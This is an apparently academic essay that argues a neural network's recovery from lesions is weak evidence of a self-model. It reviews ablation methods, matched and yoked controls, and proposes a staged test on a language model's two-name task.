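A network's recovery from damage does not show that it represents itself. *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems* (2025) comes close to inferring a self-model from resilience in its account of living things. It treats an organism's identity as a self-model that the organism keeps updating, and holds that the processes sustaining this model are the same ones that characterise resilience. But a system could be resilient without having such a model, even if every organism that has one is resilient.

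*Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) reports that after an artificial network lost 75 percent of its blocks of connections, its error fell back to within 4.7 times its level before the damage, without a retraining signal. The paper attributes this recovery to regrowth guided by a slowly changing record of which connections had mattered. Such a record would be information about the network's own structure, but the recovery alone can't show that the record was responsible, because random regrowth might also have reduced the error. Repeating the lesion with a blank or shuffled record would show how much the record contributes.

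### How much a recovery changes the odds

Let $M$ be the hypothesis that a network uses a self-model to recover, and $R$ the observation that it recovers. Bayes' rule gives the odds on $M$ after the observation:

$$\frac{P(M\mid R)}{P(\text{not } M\mid R)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(R\mid M)}{P(R\mid \text{not } M)}$$

The strength of the evidence is the probability of recovery with a self-model divided by the probability of recovery without one. Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. Seeing a recovery then multiplies the odds of a self-model by only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, which raises an initial probability of 10 percent to about 11 percent.

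Now suppose another outcome has a probability of 0.6 with a self-model and 0.05 without one. Observing it multiplies the odds by 12 and raises the same 10 percent belief to 57 percent. Even with a self-model, this outcome is less likely than recovery, but it is much better evidence because it rarely occurs without one. All four probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real network.

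Repeating the weak test doesn't help much. Ten independent recoveries would multiply the odds of a self-model by about 3.2, but recoveries of the same network are not independent, because a network with good backups will recover every time.

Recovery can be about as good without a self-model as with one. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, describes a system that damages parts of its own network, records the effects and learns to predict the effects of further changes. It can then use these predictions to choose repairs. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, this method did better than testing repairs directly with the same budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the two methods did about equally well, so how well the network withstood damage would not show which method had chosen its repairs.

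### A "self" in a robot's controller

Lesion results can also seem to reveal a self when a simpler explanation fits them equally well. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) trained simulated robots to walk, turn in place and hop in a repeating sequence. They grouped the controller's neurons by how strongly their activity rose and fell together. The largest group in each layer, which they called the "self", changed less between behaviours than the other neurons. Controllers trained only to walk had no comparable group.

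The researchers then taught the robots a new behaviour. Freezing the "self" group preserved performance better than freezing an equally large group of the other neurons, and lesioning it did more harm. The difference between the lesions was supported by 91.3 percent of resampled datasets, and confidence exceeded 99 percent when the researchers compared ranks within each change of behaviour.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues define a minimal self as whatever stays stable while the same body changes its behaviour, and they don't claim that the robots are self-aware. The stable group of neurons meets that definition. But neurons that computed something useful for all three behaviours, such as a rhythm for the legs, would also stay stable, and losing them would also do more harm than losing neurons that serve one behaviour. The lesions therefore don't show that the group represents the robot's body.

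Each controller had only one body, so whatever its behaviours shared could relate to either the body or the movements. To separate the two, an experimenter could lengthen one of the robot's legs and retrain the controller on the same gait. If the group represents the body, it should change more after this than after the controller learns a new behaviour with the original legs. The control lesions should also harm existing skills as much as the original lesion did, because groups of equal size can differ greatly in importance.

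### Confounds and their controls

Other processes can produce almost every sign of self-modelling. The table pairs each of these signs with a control. One control uses optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that reduces the network's performance least.

| Confound | What it can imitate | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | A network that detects a loss and assigns a replacement | Remove the suspected parts together as well as singly |
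| Normalisation | Compensation by later components | Freeze the scale at its intact value |
| Fixed opposition | A backup that switches on after damage | Apply graded doses of damage |
| Unnatural replacement values | Detection of a missing part | Compare types of ablation, including optimal ablation |
| Training on damage | A general ability to diagnose faults | Compare networks trained with and without damage |
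| An outside error signal | A network that finds its own faults | Freeze the weights |
| Generalisation | Survival of what the network had learned | Retrain an untrained network with the same lesion |
| Unequal severity | A special role for the damaged part | Make matched control lesions |
| Visible faulty output | Access to internal states | Hide the model's text or replace it |
| Selection of components because they changed | A dedicated repair mechanism | Choose components on one set of data and measure them on another |

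No single control is enough. Freezing a language model's weights removes the trainer's error signal, but the model can still read its own mistakes as it writes, as in the steering experiments. An experimenter can prevent this by scoring only the first token after the lesion, or by giving the damaged model text that an intact copy wrote.

### Replacement values and optimal ablation

An ablation must replace the component's output with some value, and that value can itself cause damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, which removes information about the current input, from spoofing, which adds false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers into states that never occurred in training.

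Zero ablation is especially prone to spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb later components that the task needs, because they all share the residual stream. Mean ablation is usually milder, but the mean can also be an unnatural value. If a component outputs 0 on 80 percent of inputs and 10 on the rest, its mean is 2, which later layers have never received from it.

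Li and Janson instead search for the constant $a^*$ that keeps the model's answers closest to the original ones:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on input $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. The constant carries no information about which input the model is processing, so the deletion is complete. No other replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss, because the loss from a randomly chosen replacement is an average of the losses from constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them.

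In GPT-2 small's two-name task, the loss from optimal ablation of the median component was 11.1 percent of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7 percent of that from resample ablation and 33.0 percent of that from mean ablation. The replacement values, rather than the missing information, therefore caused most of the harm in the usual tests.

Spoofing affects both steps of the argument from recovery to self-modelling. If a lesion does extra harm by inserting a strange value, later layers that only dampen that value will seem to repair a large loss. Activity that appears after the lesion may also be a response to the strange value rather than to the missing function. An experimenter should check whether the supposed fault signal also appears after optimal ablation.

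Optimal ablation has limits as a control. Li and Janson note that every possible constant may convey some false information. The method also misses the contribution of a component that adds the same useful vector on every test input, because the best constant is that vector and the ablation will show no loss. Nor is a small loss evidence that the network compensated, since the experimenter fits the constant to preserve the model's answers.

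### Matched lesions and new data

*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses matched lesions to test whether the backup heads in GPT-2 small respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. The researchers drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 whose removal came closest to the name-mover lesion in harm to the task, effect on the output and depth in the network. Their method ranked a known backup above another head about 94 percent of the time after the name-mover lesion, but only 40 percent of the time after the matched lesions, which is slightly worse than guessing.

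The backup heads therefore respond to which heads are missing, not just to how much damage there is. But a head that only read what the name movers normally write to the residual stream would respond just as specifically.

Choosing components because they changed after damage exaggerates their role, as with the most helpful neurons in Llama-7B. To avoid this, *Conditional Co-Ablation* scored heads on one set of prompts and measured their contribution to repair on another. The two rankings agreed in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The effect seems real, but the score is a poor guide to how much any one head repairs.

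An even stricter method is to choose the components before making any lesion. Ahmad and colleagues chose components using only the model's weights, then fitted a straight line to each component's response at three doses of damage. The lines predicted the responses at two other doses with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range.

### Controls for monitoring in small agents

In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) used several of these ideas to test whether small artificial agents monitor their own messages. Two agents had to coordinate, but each could observe only its own state. At each step, an agent could send one of six tokens or stay silent, and sending a token carried a small penalty. The agent then received an echo of its last message, but a quarter of the time a random token replaced it.

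A mismatch between the message and the echo raised an agent's chance of speaking at the next step by 23 percentage points. The agents might have learned to react to any token on that input line. Wu and Xiao therefore trained other agents with a yoked control, in which the line carried the same agent's token from a different episode, so it had the same statistics but no connection to the current message. These agents communicated about as well as the first group, but a mismatch changed their chance of speaking by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The researchers had decided in advance how to judge this result.

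In another version, each agent received its own token and its partner's, unlabeled and in random order. Changing an agent's own token raised its chance of speaking by 24 points, compared with 7 points for changing its partner's. The agents had therefore learned to tell their own messages from their partner's. The corrections they sent after a mismatch raised the partner's accuracy by about 8 points compared with a token from another episode.

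Wu and Xiao report that an agent's internal state contains the message it intended to send, not the altered one. This is less convincing than the rest of the evidence because the agent produces its message directly from that state, so the result is almost guaranteed.

The experiments show that the agents learned to monitor messages, which they could do only because the environment returned a copy. The experiments don't involve a lesion, and the agents had practised with faulty echoes throughout the later stages of training. Even so, studies of recovery need a control like the yoked signal.

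### A complete test

An experimenter could apply these controls to a language model in the following order, using the two-name task as an example.

1. **Preregister the lesion.** Before collecting results, the experimenter writes down which components to damage, how severely, and what will count as recovery. The plan includes matched control lesions. Random lesions of equal severity can hit different units, so Guest and colleagues recommend repeating them at each level and averaging the results.
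2. **Measure recovery.** The weights and the normalisation scale stay fixed, and the model can't see its own faulty output.
3. **Find a candidate monitoring signal.** The experimenter looks for activity that distinguishes the damaged model from an intact model with strange input and from models with matched control lesions. Half of the texts serve for the search and the other half for checking the result.
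4. **Remove the signal while sparing the task.** The experimenter replaces the signal with its average value in the intact model, then tests both the damaged and the intact model.
5. **Restore the signal.** Putting back a recording of it should bring back the recovery.
6. **Try unseen lesions.** These differ from the earlier ones in location, type and severity.

The search in the third step has to include the damaged model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers measure each one only in the intact model. A monitor that stays inactive until something fails could be just as hard to find.

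The replacement value also matters in the fourth step. If the experimenter sets a fault signal to zero, later components might process this as "no fault", a severe fault or a meaningless input. The signal's average in the intact network better represents normal operation, and random activity of the same size can serve as a control.

Phua's grid agents show what a clean removal looks like, since deleting their self-model ruined their confidence judgements and barely affected the task. For recovery, the useful measure is how much more the signal matters after damage than before it:

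$$I = (P_{\text{damaged, on}} - P_{\text{damaged, off}}) - (P_{\text{intact, on}} - P_{\text{intact, off}})$$

$P$ is performance, and "on" and "off" refer to the candidate signal. In a hypothetical example, removing the signal lowers the damaged model's logit margin from 2.5 to 1.2 and the intact model's from 3.0 to 2.9. The difference between these drops, $I$, is 1.3 − 0.1 = 1.2 logits, so the signal matters mainly after damage.

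An ordinary backup would give the same result. The experimenter can distinguish a backup from a monitor by varying what is restored in the fifth step. Suppose the correct answer is "Mary", and the experimenter inserts the candidate activity from another damaged run in which the correct answer was "Anna". The model should recover "Mary" if the activity carries information about the fault, but favour "Anna" if it carries the answer itself. The two sentences should list their names in different orders, because a component might carry the position of the correct name instead of the name.

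A yoked control replaces the signal with one recorded from a run with a different lesion. If the original signal identifies the fault, the replacement should restore less function or trigger the wrong compensation. Inserting the original signal into an intact model should also make that model compensate for a fault it doesn't have.

Testing a network on new lesions can help distinguish a self-model from a simple alarm. A self-model should let the network predict which of its abilities a lesion has impaired, for example by lowering its confidence only on the affected tasks. Tomaszewski shows that a system can learn to make such predictions. In 30 networks, raising the number of tested pairs of parts from 4 to 56 cut the average error on untested lesions from 0.0335 to 0.0148.

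As a control, Tomaszewski shuffled which effect was paired with which lesion. The error was 0.0740, compared with 0.0138 for the correct pairing, so the predictions depended on what each lesion had done. The model was still incomplete because it did not reliably identify parts that work only in combination. Tomaszewski also built the cycle of damage and learning into the system, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a model.

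The possible results support different conclusions:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| No recovery with the weights fixed and the output hidden | Any recovery seen without these controls depended on retraining or visible errors |
| Recovery without a signal specific to the fault | Robustness or ordinary backups, unless the search missed a signal |
| A specific signal, but recovery continues without it | A trace that the repair doesn't use, or a monitor that has a backup |
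| Removing the signal harms the intact model as much as the damaged one | A component that the task needs in general |
| Removing the signal stops recovery, and a recording from another text brings back that text's answer | A backup that carries the answer |
| Removing the signal stops recovery, and a recording from another text brings back the right answer | Self-monitoring for that fault |
| The signal also works for unseen lesions, and the model predicts their effects on its abilities | A self-model, at least of those abilities |

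### If the monitor is spread through the network

A defender of self-modelling can reply that a real monitor may have no separate parts to remove. The regrowing lizard pattern makes this plausible. Masumori and colleagues found that erasing a small patch affected cells far beyond it, and some of those cells deviated most only after a delay. Recovery depended on small fluctuations across most of the pattern. If a network monitored itself in this distributed way, removing a few units might have no effect, while removing many would also destroy its ability to do the task.

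A monitor might also have backups of its own. That could be why most restarts remained after McKenzie and colleagues removed features linked to self-correction, although those features might have been only a small part of the mechanism.

A negative result is therefore also limited evidence. With the invented probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05, failing to see the positive outcome multiplies the odds of a self-model by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42. If a distributed monitor had only a 0.1 chance of producing that outcome, the factor would be 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, and a negative result would barely change the odds.

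The possibility of a distributed monitor weakens the case against self-modelling, but it doesn't make recovery better evidence for self-modelling, because a network with ordinary backup components can recover without a monitor.

Experimenters can make a negative result more informative by testing their method on a network known to have a monitor. They could train a copy of the model to detect faults and guide its own repair, using a signal spread over many units, and then run the same search and removal on it. If the method finds the planted monitor but nothing similar in the original model, the original probably lacks a monitor of that kind. If the method misses the planted monitor, its failure to find one in the original is very weak evidence that none exists there.
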